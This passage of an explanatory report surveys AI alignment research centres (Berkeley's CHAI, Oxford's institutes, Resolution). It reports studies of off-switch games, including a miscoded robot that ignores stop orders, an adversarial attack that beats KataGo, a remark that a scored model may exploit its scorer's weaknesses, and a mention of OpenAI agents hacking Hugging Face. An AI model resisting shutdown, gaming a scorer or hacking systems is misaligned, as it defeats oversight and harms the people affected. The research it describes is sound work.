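The proof assumes that the robot has the right kind of uncertainty. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gave an example in which there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer has made a sign error in the robot's reward function. A robot with this error expects a certain action to be good whatever the human turns out to want, so it learns nothing useful from an order to stop and carries on. In 5 per cent of cases this reduces the human's payoff by 50, which lowers her average payoff by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so she loses on average however she plays.

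If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, she can play it safe and earn 0.9 on average. Even then, a faulty robot may find a way to avoid the situations in which the switch works. The objection is serious because people most need an off switch when something in the design has gone wrong, which is also when the proof's assumptions are most likely to fail. Uncertainty can still be useful, though, because designers can hard-code obedience to the switch and also give the robot some reason to leave the switch alone.

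Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether the machine would receive the human's answer correctly. He imagines an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant estimates that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. The gap is so small that if the assistant confuses yes and no in more than about 1.2 per cent of cases, it does better to book without asking.

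Neth also points out that the proof assumes a machine that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. A machine that gives special weight to the worst outcome may rationally avoid information, because information can mislead. A referee suggested that developers could choose not to build such machines. Neth replies that many people are cautious in this way and may want their assistants to be too.

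The centre's own researchers found another gap. The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped that assumption. In their example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of the operating system, and the assistant knows whether its code was written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

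| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since old code does little harm at worst. So even a perfectly rational user gets the most from an assistant that sometimes acts without asking her. In some cases, the obvious remedies of giving the human more information, or the machine less, make the best assistant defer less often.

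The centre has answered its critics mainly by relaxing the assumptions in later papers. Before the work on unequal information, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) had found a way to solve assistance games without assuming a rational human, in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers elsewhere have also worked on the problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original assumptions are usually unrealistic and works out what the robot will do for any belief and any pattern of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), working in Dublin and Lugano, proved again that a machine must be uncertain about what the human wants to leave the switch alone. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean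 Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game.

This counts as progress in method. The centre's researchers turned a vague worry into a precise question that others could check, correct and extend. It is now clearer that uncertainty about human wishes is necessary in these models but not sufficient. But this work all concerns idealised agents. Neth notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to a rule such as maximising expected utility, so the theorems don't establish whether a chatbot would resist being switched off.

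### From theory to working assistants

There is no sign that any company has trained a widely used AI system by solving an assistance game. Developers mostly rely on human feedback. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a Berkeley paper, calls assistance games a poorly studied way to train assistants and gives two reasons why researchers had largely dismissed them for complex tasks. Planning while unsure of the goal takes an enormous amount of computation, and the assistant needs an accurate model of how people behave, or it will misread them. Malik and colleagues had cut the computation sharply, but experiments still involved small grids and fewer than 20 possible goals.

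Laidlaw and colleagues worked on a much larger problem. In a version of the building game Minecraft, a person builds a particular house and the assistant must help without seeing the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each incorrect one loses a point.

PPO, a standard learning method, failed because most of the assistant's early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search procedure adapted from the Go program AlphaZero uses those predictions to plan. The team modelled the person by combining planning with imitation of recordings from five human players.

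In simulation, with the team's preferred model of a human player, AssistanceZero built about 26 per cent of the house and cut the player's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert, as developers do early in chatbot training, built about 3 per cent and saved only four actions. Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. If a player removed one or two blocks that AssistanceZero had misplaced, it often removed the others.

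The experiment shows that assistance games can work on problems far larger than before, and the team released its code and models so that others can check. The team did not test whether assistance games beat full training on human feedback, the method companies use, because that method was hard to apply to the game. It compared AssistanceZero only with the method's imitation stage. The team also had not trained a language model with assistance games, but it sketched how this might work. The assistant would talk to a second model playing a user with a hidden task, and a third model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. This training would give the assistant a reason to ask questions and less incentive to merely appear successful.

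A year later, the centre's theorists studied how well any such assistant can perform over many rounds with a human whose wishes change (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*). They compared the pair's total reward with the most that any fixed pair of strategies could have earned, judged in hindsight. Their algorithms guarantee close to 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of that best total in the long run. The average shortfall from 63 per cent halves each time the number of rounds grows about 16-fold, or about fourfold if the human and assistant agree on a code beforehand. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

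These are the first efficient methods for repeated assistance games with a proven guarantee, and Russell is a co-author. They matter for his plan because he wants systems that are provably beneficial, not just ones that seem to work. But the guarantee holds only if the person also follows a prescribed algorithm, which real people won't do, and if the sequence of the person's wishes doesn't depend on how the game goes.

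This is slow progress towards Russell's aim of reorienting AI research. In 2022 he wrote that the centre was in "only the first phase" of developing its new model, and the central experiment on real players came three years later. A small university group could hardly have redirected an industry alone, and its researchers designed the Minecraft game partly so that academic labs could afford to run it. Still, developers have had ten years to adopt assistance games and have chosen other methods.

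### Beating superhuman Go programs

One of the centre's best-known results is *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), in which Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, including Russell, attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. They trained a second program against a fixed copy of KataGo and gave it access to KataGo's network so that it could predict KataGo's replies. The second program learned to make KataGo form a large ring of stones and then to surround and capture the ring, though it never became a strong player in the ordinary sense. The attack worked because KataGo failed to detect the danger to the ring in time.

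An attacking program won more than 97 per cent of its games against the Go program KataGo running at superhuman settings, using what Russell called "a silly strategy that no human would fall for". The strategy also worked against other leading Go programs, and a strong amateur could learn it and win without a computer's help.

The Go result grew out of several years' work at Berkeley. As a doctoral student at the centre, Gleave had already shown that an opponent could make a trained system fail by behaving in ways that looked almost random. He later founded FAR AI, a safety research organisation, which shares the credit for the Go work.

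KataGo remained vulnerable to the attack even after its developers had trained it on examples. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-built positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different kind of neural network. Some stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

This is the clearest testable finding from researchers connected to the centre. Anyone who learns the trick can check that a Go system far better than humans on average can still be unreliable, contrary to what many people had assumed. The work concerns robustness, which belongs to AI safety in general, but it also bears on alignment because developers often train one AI system to produce answers that another scores highly. If the scorer has weaknesses like KataGo's, training may reward the first system for exploiting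 them.

### Papers, policy and graduates

Russell reported that from May 2022 to April 2023 the centre's student researchers published 32 papers and four students completed doctorates. In his previous report, which covered 18 months, he counted 54 papers and six doctorates, although one of the six people, Karthika Mohan, was finishing a postdoctoral post.

Such totals are a poor measure of the centre's alignment work, because its lists include papers on topics ranging from recommender systems to the diagnosis of hepatitis B. They also include work that mattered in ways the centre hadn't planned. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student there, led the creation of MMLU, a test of language models' knowledge across dozens of subjects, which AI companies used for years to advertise their models. MMLU doesn't measure whether a model does what people intend. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021),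 by Alexander Turner and colleagues, is closer to the centre's purpose. It gives a mathematical form to the old argument that machines with very different goals would tend to keep their options open.

Russell also spent a great deal of time on public and political work, on the view that "solutions are irrelevant if they are ignored". In the year to May 2023 he gave hundreds of talks and interviews, attended a meeting on AI at 10 Downing Street and met the staff of several US senators. The centre says he played a decisive part in getting recommender systems, which choose what people see online, classed as "high-risk" in the European Union's AI Act. A draft included this classification, but the final law left it out. Jonathan Stray, a senior scientist at the centre, co-wrote a brief to the US Supreme Court in a case about platforms' liability for their recommendations. The brief came up in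 oral argument, but the Court decided the case without settling the question.

Its graduates are stronger evidence that Open Philanthropy's plan worked. CHAI names 15 former doctoral students and where they went:

| Type of employer | Number | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Safety non-profits | 5 | FAR AI (two), Center for AI Safety, METR, MATS |
| Frontier labs | 4 | Google DeepMind (two), OpenAI (two) |
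| University faculties | 3 | MIT, Princeton, Stanford |
| Other companies | 3 | Meta, Cruise, Hortus AI |

Gleave and Hendrycks lead their own organisations. METR tests what advanced models can do, and MATS trains new alignment researchers. At least two of the four people at frontier labs joined safety teams. The list is incomplete, since it omits Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon. Some of the jobs may also have changed.

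The centre can't take credit for all of these careers. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now at MIT, and Dorsa Sadigh, now at Stanford, began their doctorates several years before it opened, and talented Berkeley students would have found good jobs anyway. Rohin Shah's career is better evidence of what the grant achieved. He started his doctorate working on software that writes programs, and joined the centre in his fourth year after becoming convinced that AI safety mattered. He then went to work on safety at DeepMind. The centre gave him supervisors and colleagues in the field without his having to leave Berkeley, which is the kind of easier entry Open Philanthropy had hoped to pay for.

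## Why did Oxford close the Future of Humanity Institute?

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024 and has never explained the decision in detail. Unlike Russell's centre at Berkeley, which does computer science inside a computer science laboratory, the institute studied AI, pandemics and the long-term future inside a philosophy faculty. The most likely explanation for the closure is that the Faculty of Philosophy had to administer a large institute whose work it did not much value, and that the institute's leaders neglected their relationship with the faculty.

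### How the institute worked

Nick Bostrom, the founder, wanted to spare his researchers the ordinary duties of academic life. Ough (2025) reports in *The Misfit Prodigy* that he compared them to jewels, which needed a setting with as few distractions as possible. They did not have to teach, and they rarely met to plan or organise. Most meetings were for discussing ideas.

The institute took years to win this freedom. At first it had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom, and Sandberg recalls that they felt strong pressure to write papers other academics would recognise. They also depended on projects with agreed outputs. From 2006 to 2008 the main one was an EU project on the ethics of human enhancement, the use of drugs, genetics or other technology to improve people's abilities. Later the reinsurance company Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on whether insurers that rely on the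 same catastrophe models might fail together.

The pressure eased when Open Philanthropy gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, with few conditions. The 2018 grant came from what was then the largest donation in the Faculty's history, and was more than three times the total of about £4.2 million that James Martin's school at Oxford, Amlin and private donors had given by 2016.

Bostrom hired for general thinking ability and a willingness to work on questions with no established method. Anders Sandberg had trained in computational neuroscience, Eric Drexler was an engineer known for his ideas on nanotechnology, and Toby Ord had moved from computer science to philosophy. Applicants for ordinary posts often seemed too narrow, so in 2018 the institute started a Research Scholars Programme, which gave promising young people two years to learn and explore.

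Sandberg likens the institute to a greenhouse. Its researchers picked a neglected topic, showed that progress was possible, attracted others to it and then moved on. Work on human enhancement mostly ended around 2010, once the academic debate had settled into fixed positions and AI looked more urgent. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about machines far more capable than people.

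The AI governance programme became the institute's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. According to Sandberg, it left to escape the Faculty's restrictions, not simply because it had outgrown the institute.

### What came out of it

Much of the institute's work consisted of developing concepts, such as the "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas described in 2016. Suppose ten people can each release a piece of information that would do more harm than good, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With 50 people it is 92 per cent. Individuals can reduce this risk by giving weight to what the others think, but it is better to set up institutions that coordinate the decision.

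In alignment, a 2012 paper by Bostrom clearly stated two ideas that people were already discussing: that capable machines would tend to accumulate resources, and that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. Stuart Armstrong, one of the institute's first technical AI safety researchers, worked on how to interrupt an AI system safely.

The institute also pioneered systematic surveys of AI experts about when machines might match human abilities. Researchers repeated the 2017 survey in 2022 and 2023, and the expected dates became earlier. A repeatable survey is a modest advance in method, though Sandberg concedes that the experts disagree widely and there is good reason to doubt their forecasts.

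Many people from the institute went on to influential jobs. Jan Leike led alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic, and he and other former staff helped create methods that developers now use. Ough estimates that dozens of former staff work at leading AI companies, think tanks and government agencies.

The institute's supporters sometimes give it too much credit. Sandberg lists "existential risk" (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential) among the concepts invented there, but the institute's own list of papers dates Bostrom's article on the subject to 2002, three years before the institute opened. Sandberg also acknowledges that outside associates did most of the work to build several of these fields. Ough thinks that others would have invented AI governance without the institute, but with fewer trained people, and that the world would have been slower to notice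 the dangers of AI.

Some people also doubt the quality of the research. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that much of it was poor and might have harmed people's understanding of global risks. She objects to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate risks when the same institutions and incentives can make all of them worse. Seth Baum, who works at a think tank on catastrophic risks, thinks Bostrom's picture of a single AI breaking out and taking over is dated, because AI seems to be developing as many systems side by side. But he gives the institute credit for backing its public claims with serious research.

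These criticisms are hard to settle because the institute was better at posing questions than at testing answers. Widespread use of a concept does not show that it helps predict what will happen.

### How relations broke down

In 2019 some staff held an exercise on what might end the institute, and many of them suggested some form of "administrative headwinds", including a hiring freeze. Several staff told Ough that relations with the Faculty had worsened after a new chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment.

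The grant for COVID-19 forecasts fell through in 2020. Jan Kulveit, who led the project, then worried that universities handle grants too slowly for a crisis, and that this slowness would also be a problem for other risks the institute studied.

The freeze on hiring and fundraising began the same year and was lifted only occasionally, after negotiation. Because contracts were short, the freeze could shrink the institute without the Faculty dismissing anyone. By June 2022 staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level. That month Tanya Singh, who had sometimes worked 22-hour days to keep the institute running, also left. The Faculty lent the institute a part-time administrator, who covered a fraction of her hours.

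The institute's attempts to gain more independence did not help. It asked Open Philanthropy, its biggest donor, to make the case to Oxford's vice-chancellor, and staff say this was badly received.

In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned. In his letter to Bostrom, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with his staff and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Cotton-Barratt shared the letter with colleagues and some allies of the institute, and somebody else passed it to the Faculty. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said it set the institute back administratively by about a year.

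In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to a mailing list in 1996, because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. In the email he asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. The university suspended him while it investigated, and barred him from contacting his colleagues. Staff wanted to know the institute's status, but by their account the university would not talk to them, on the grounds that this was a matter for the director. In August 2023 the university told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He then returned to his duties.

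Senior staff tried to solve the institute's problems during these years. They considered hiring a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom directed its research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, or leaving the university. They also discussed a transfer with the physicists. None of these changes happened, and in late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at the institute, heard about the closure in March 2024 from an IT worker, who told him he would have to return his computer.

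### Bureaucracy or bad management?

Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage the institute. In a vaguer public statement, which Ough quotes in full, Oxford said that it regularly considers how best to organise its research and had decided to close the institute after doing so. It also recognised the institute's "important contribution" to the field.

Every former staff member Ough interviewed believed that the Faculty had meant the freezes to stifle their work. Bostrom said the Faculty was used to replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another every 40 years, whereas his research plans were designed to change.

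Other insiders put more of the blame on the institute. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former senior member of staff, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Some of the offences were trivial. Staff used Gmail when they were supposed to use Outlook, and travelled without risk assessments. Once they forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a visitor, and the Faculty ended up paying the monthly charges. None of this would justify closing an institute, but it shows how the Faculty might have come to see a well-funded research group as a source of extra work.

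The two sides partly agree. Sandberg writes of a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he also lists failures by the institute itself. He says it put too little effort into university politics, seriously misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew.

The freeze began before Cotton-Barratt resigned and more than two years before Bostrom's old email became public, so neither event can have caused it, though both may have made the institute harder to save. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had played any part in the closure and it said no. Oxford has not contradicted him.

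Oxford's explanation about capacity is plausible, at least in part. Sandberg himself says the Faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring was one reason so much of the 2018 grant went unspent. But within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty, with entirely new staff and much more emphasis on classical philosophy. A new lab may be far less work to run than an institute that once had 40 staff, but the Faculty was evidently willing to host AI research in a more familiar form.

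### Different ideas of good work

Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the Faculty measured success by papers in prestigious, peer-reviewed journals that other scholars would cite, while the institute valued "cool ideas that could improve the world".

This difference matters because the host does much of a centre's administrative work. Appointing a researcher takes roughly the same paperwork whether they write for philosophy journals or machine learning conferences, but only the philosophy papers add much to a philosophy faculty's reputation. Grants also take up time. Releasing one small grant took 308 emails, which would be about 15 hours of work at three minutes per email. The Faculty could reasonably ask why it should spend that time on research it would not have chosen to fund.

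The mismatch affected who could work at the institute. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to arrange a senior appointment for someone whose main discipline was not philosophy. The Faculty also insisted on conventional academic careers, which in his view kept out some candidates from under-represented groups. The Faculty had some reason for caution, since philosophers are poorly placed to judge an engineer or a biologist, but the institute had been set up to bring such people together.

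More money worsened the institute's relationship with the Faculty. While the institute relied on ordinary research grants, it had to produce some work that the Faculty would recognise. Once donors stopped asking for such work, the institute's research moved further from the Faculty's standards. The institute was also growing, so it needed more support from the Faculty's administrators.

### The Global Priorities Institute

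The Future of Humanity Institute can be compared with the Global Priorities Institute, in the same Faculty, which studied how people can do the most good, including whether they should give priority to the far future. Open Philanthropy supported this institute too, in February 2023, and later recommended two further grants worth £2,395,000, which it paid through Oxford and an outside charity, the Effective Ventures Foundation.

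The Global Priorities Institute, the younger institute, was much closer to what a philosophy faculty expects. Its *History of GPI* lists papers by its staff in leading philosophy journals such as *Ethics* and *Noûs*, along with 20 academic workshops and two series of memorial lectures. The institute's training programme for economists placed 14 people at universities including Stanford, MIT and Chicago.

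Its researchers worked on alignment while publishing conventionally. Elliott Thornley published a paper in *Philosophical Studies* that treated the shutdown problem as a puzzle in decision theory. He then proposed a solution using incomplete preferences, where the system has no preference between some outcomes, and later worked with others on training such systems. His colleague David Thorstad criticised mathematical arguments that AI systems would seek power. A philosophy department can recognise such work without lowering its standards or learning those of another field.

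| | Future of Humanity Institute | Global Priorities Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 2005–2024 | 2018–2025 |
| Main fields | Philosophy, computer science, mathematics, engineering, biosecurity | Philosophy, economics, psychology |
| Typical work | Books, technical reports, new concepts, policy advice, journal papers | Journal and working papers, workshops, lectures |
| Reason given for closure | A general statement about how Oxford organises research | None on its own page |

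The Global Priorities Institute also closed, at the end of July 2025, after seven years. Until then, comparing it with the Future of Humanity Institute had seemed to show that a centre could survive in the Faculty if it behaved more like a department. Ough made this point in 2024 and again in his 2025 book, calling the Global Priorities Institute "more academically legible". The institute's page gives no reason for the closure, so it is unclear whether the Faculty, the funders or the institute's own leaders were responsible.

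The directors of the Global Priorities Institute had other jobs to go back to. Vivalt explains in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she took leave from the University of Toronto to run the institute and would still return there each autumn to teach. This kind of arrangement protects the director's career but gives the institute no permanent post of its own.

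The comparison still suggests that the Faculty had no general objection to donor-funded research on the far future, since it hosted the second institute for more than a year after closing the first. Work that other academics can easily understand may make a centre's daily relations easier, but it evidently does not make the centre permanent.

### Which of these problems would other centres face?

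Some of the problems were specific to the institute. Few directors have to answer for an email like Bostrom's, and few centres outgrow the faculty that houses them. A different director might also have spent more time with the Faculty or asked someone else to. The institute depended so heavily on Bostrom that, after his suspension, there was nobody the university would discuss the institute's future with.

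Other problems would arise under any director. A centre that depends on temporary grants needs its host university to approve new contracts and accept new funding, and a host that loses interest can stop doing either without showing that the research is bad. This risk is greatest for centres whose staff come from several disciplines, because their best work may count for little in the department that employs them. Berkeley's centre is safer in this respect because good research on assistance games also counts as good computer science.

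Even so, the institute lasted 19 years after starting with funding for only three. Bostrom told Ough that he wished he had closed it himself in 2019 or 2020, when the new rules and procedures were accumulating.

The governance team tried another solution by leaving Oxford and becoming an independent centre, which Sandberg describes as one of the leading institutions in its field. Governments and companies became much more interested in AI soon afterwards, which would probably have helped the centre wherever it was, so its success can't be credited to the move alone. But the centre could hire during those years, while the colleagues who stayed at Oxford mostly could not. They had also discussed leaving, but were reluctant to give up their association with the university.

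## How do university groups compare with companies and independent non-profits?

The governance team that left the University of Oxford gave up Oxford's famous name but could hire whom it liked. Alignment researchers face a similar trade-off when they choose an employer. Employers differ mainly in their access to the strongest models, computing power, pay, freedom to choose and publish research, and how long their support lasts.

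### Access and computing

A safety researcher at a frontier lab can often study a model before its release and find out how the company trained it. Most outsiders can only send the model questions and read its answers. To look inside a network or retrain it, they need an open model, which is one whose developer has published the numbers the model learned in training. The best open models are less capable than the best closed ones.

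Outside access also became less dependable in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in July that export controls had made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Resolution, an alignment non-profit that started in June 2026, expects some of the strongest models to stay out of general use for long periods. It thinks outside groups may have to invest heavily in security before they can use these models, and that companies may not always be free to decide who gets access. Strict security would probably be especially hard for a university department, where students come and go with their own laptops.

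A company job doesn't guarantee access either. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that some employees say they have little more access than academics.

The gap in computing is easier to measure. Few alignment projects need to train a leading model, which in 2025 took more than 100,000 processors and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer. Everyday use of AI is therefore a better comparison. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $550,000 over a year of 230 working days.

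The average Alignment Project award of £450,000 (about $600,000) would cover one researcher's AI use at that rate for 13 months and leave nothing for a salary. The £80,000 for computing in the earlier example would last nine weeks. List prices are higher than OpenAI's own cost of providing the AI, but they are close to what a university without a discount would pay. Academics therefore have a reason to choose problems that need less computing, such as proofs and experiments on small models.

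### Pay

The average doctoral stipend in computer science is roughly a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. The gap is smaller for professors, who earn far more than students. But students and postdoctoral researchers run most of the experiments in a university group, and they are the people companies can most easily hire away.

Companies also attract researchers for reasons other than pay. Rowan Zellers, a computer scientist, turned down all his academic offers in 2022. In *Why I chose OpenAI over academia*, he gives two main reasons: he thought he could best pursue the work he cared about at OpenAI, and San Francisco suited him and his partner. This is one person's account, but it suggests that higher university salaries alone would not have kept every researcher in academia.

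### Freedom to choose and publish

Companies once gave their researchers a good deal of freedom. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and now runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that he had been "relatively well-insulated" from commercial work. He suspects such insulation would be harder now. Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened control over publication from around 2022, as they began to sell products and compete more directly.

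One former OpenAI employee described the company's review process as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff, who checked papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said most comments from outside the research team were about how the work would look, not whether it was right. Researchers who expected a refusal became reluctant to start certain projects. A former researcher also said it was much easier to publish claims about the benefits of AI than about its drawbacks.

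These accounts are anonymous, and Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds many of the non-profits that compete with companies for staff. A company may also have good reasons to review papers, since some could reveal trade secrets or help people misuse a model. Still, if researchers drop projects because they expect to be refused, outsiders can't tell from what the company publishes.

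A different kind of openness was at issue in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who then wrote to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that staff had until then been able to disagree openly and seek help from outside experts. Two of the three had worked closely with outside groups, one during an investigation of OpenAI agents that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. They say they stayed within their jobs and that OpenAI was still writing the rules during the investigation.

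The letter gives only the researchers' side. They feared that the dismissals would have a "chilling" effect on colleagues, a concern also reported in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026). They asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outsiders and to keep its promise of employee-like access for independent evaluators. This matters to universities too, because academics who want to study a closed model often need someone inside the company who is willing to talk to them.

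A professor does not normally need a communications department's approval to publish a paper, though a grant or a company partner may impose conditions. Non-profits, like universities, have no shareholders, but they have to convince donors. Dan Hendrycks, who now directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in one kind of interpretability research "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Transformer describes a community in which funders, company staff and non-profit researchers often know each other socially and work in the same few buildings. They can share information quickly, but they may come to favour the same few ideas.

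### How long the support lasts

Universities offer both the most secure jobs in the field and some of the least secure. A tenured professor can work on one problem for decades, while a postdoctoral researcher may have to leave after two years.

Companies can pay for long projects but can also end them suddenly. OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it. The team was meant to find ways of controlling AI much more capable than people. The Decoder reports that Yoshua Bengio cited the team's closure when explaining his doubts about commercial labs. Google DeepMind has also pulled back from some of its interpretability work, according to Transformer. Such changes may be sensible if the research isn't working, but a tenured professor could have continued it.

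Most non-profits depend on one grant after another, as university centres do. But non-profits have no permanent faculty, so if the money stops, their senior researchers lose their jobs along with everyone else.

### David Krueger's comparison

In *AI x-risk reduction* (2021), David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, explained that he chose a post at Cambridge over one in industry mainly because he could train more researchers there. He estimated that an academic could produce about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three in industry. If each of them trained others at the same rate, the next five years would add about 100 people in academia and nine in industry.

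Growth on that scale would require nearly all the students to become professors, but only three of the 15 former students on the Berkeley centre's list did. One reader also objected that good research may attract more people than direct supervision does, because it gives them new problems to work on.

Krueger's other main reason was that professors can speak more freely. Tenure protects them, many academics are somewhat suspicious of people who work for big technology companies, and those companies are unlikely to support rules that threaten their business. He thought academia would start to look clearly better within five to ten years, but accepted that someone very confident that dangerous AI would arrive sooner might do better in industry.

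Krueger returned to the question in September 2022, after about a year as a professor. People kept telling him that time was short, that they needed the newest models, and that universities rewarded the wrong topics. On timing, he replied that people should not plan only for the most likely date, because if AI arrived very soon there might be little anyone could do. A reader argued the opposite, that if AI arrives early, few people will have worked on the problem by then, so each person's work matters more. Who is right depends largely on how hard alignment is, which is unknown.

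Krueger expected open models and cooperation from companies to help university researchers get access to large models. He also suspected that junior staff at companies found large models clumsy to use and had their projects chosen for them. A DeepMind researcher replied that both points were mostly wrong at DeepMind, though projects there tended to involve larger teams than in academia. Krueger acknowledged that he had done less work with large models than he wanted. He thought safety research was becoming easier to publish, and that academic standards of rigour helped researchers tell whether they were making progress.

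He enjoyed the job, though marking and administration took more time than he had expected and teaching took less. Cambridge would not normally let him supervise more than eight doctoral students at once. He expected to spend about $1 million a year, and donors at the time had so much to give that he wondered whether he should be doing something that could use $10 million. A professor's group may therefore stay small even when funding is plentiful.

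Krueger has since turned more to public work. According to Mattila's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he spent six months helping to set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, now AISI, and left in early 2024. He is now an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, and CIFAR's *David Krueger* lists his work as technical research, outreach, governance and advocacy. He is also the founding chief executive of Evitable, a non-profit that aims to help society confront the risks of AI (Krueger, 2026).

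In 2026 he said on the podcast For Humanity that research alone would not be enough and that people had less than five years to change course. By his 2021 reasoning, such a short deadline weakens the case for training students, but not his argument about speaking freely. He has kept his university post while speaking freely more often.

### Resolution

The founders of Resolution, first called Sequent, chose to work outside both companies and universities. They include Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at AISI; two colleagues from AISI's alignment team; and researchers from Timaeus, a non-profit that studies how neural networks learn. Daniel Murfet of Timaeus had already given up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. The AISI team had run the Alignment Project, so the British government lost several of the people behind its main alignment programme.

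Resolution's founders want better reasons to expect that an AI far more capable than people will be safe before anyone builds one. They think companies mostly fix problems as they appear, using methods that work but without knowing when those methods will fail. Resolution plans to pursue several lines of theory at once and test them in experiments.

One aim is to prove that, under stated assumptions, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerably low level as a system gets more training and data. The founders do not expect to prove this for real neural networks, but they hope to bring real training closer to the conditions under which the proofs hold.

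They also expect the different theories to fill each other's gaps. For example, a proof may show that honest answers are the best strategy in a debate between two AI systems, but this is of little use if ordinary training never leads the systems to that strategy. A theory of how networks learn could help researchers find out whether it does. Researchers in separate organisations might exchange such ideas only every six months, which would allow few exchanges if very powerful AI is only a few years away.

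Resolution plans to have AI systems do much of the mathematics and experimental work. A result would have to pass both theoretical checks and experiments, so the researchers could reject more false leads. The founders admit that none of their ideas is very likely to succeed on its own and that automation may not work in time. Some mistakes will also be hard to catch, especially where the work depends on judging which questions are worth asking.

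Resolution's founders chose not to join a company because they want to be free to say so loudly if they find only obstacles. They also think alignment research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that urgent work on current models would draw them away from their own research. Resolution will publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could help people do harm. Its research directors will choose their own topics and staff, much as professors do.

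In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution. Resolution says $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on its hiring and its need for computing. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires (2026). The base grant alone is more than six times what the same funder had given Russell's centre at Berkeley by June 2022.

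Resolution expects to have 40 to 80 full-time staff two years after its launch. It promises pay well above academic and non-profit norms, though it won't match the equity that frontier labs give employees. It is independent of the companies, but for now its only funder is Coefficient Giving, on which much of the field already relies.

Resolution does not plan to train people who still need a lot of supervision. Its founders acknowledge that it may therefore reduce opportunities for young researchers, particularly if it hires the experienced people who would have supervised them. Resolution may well do some research faster than a university could, but it will depend on universities and training programmes for most of its future staff.

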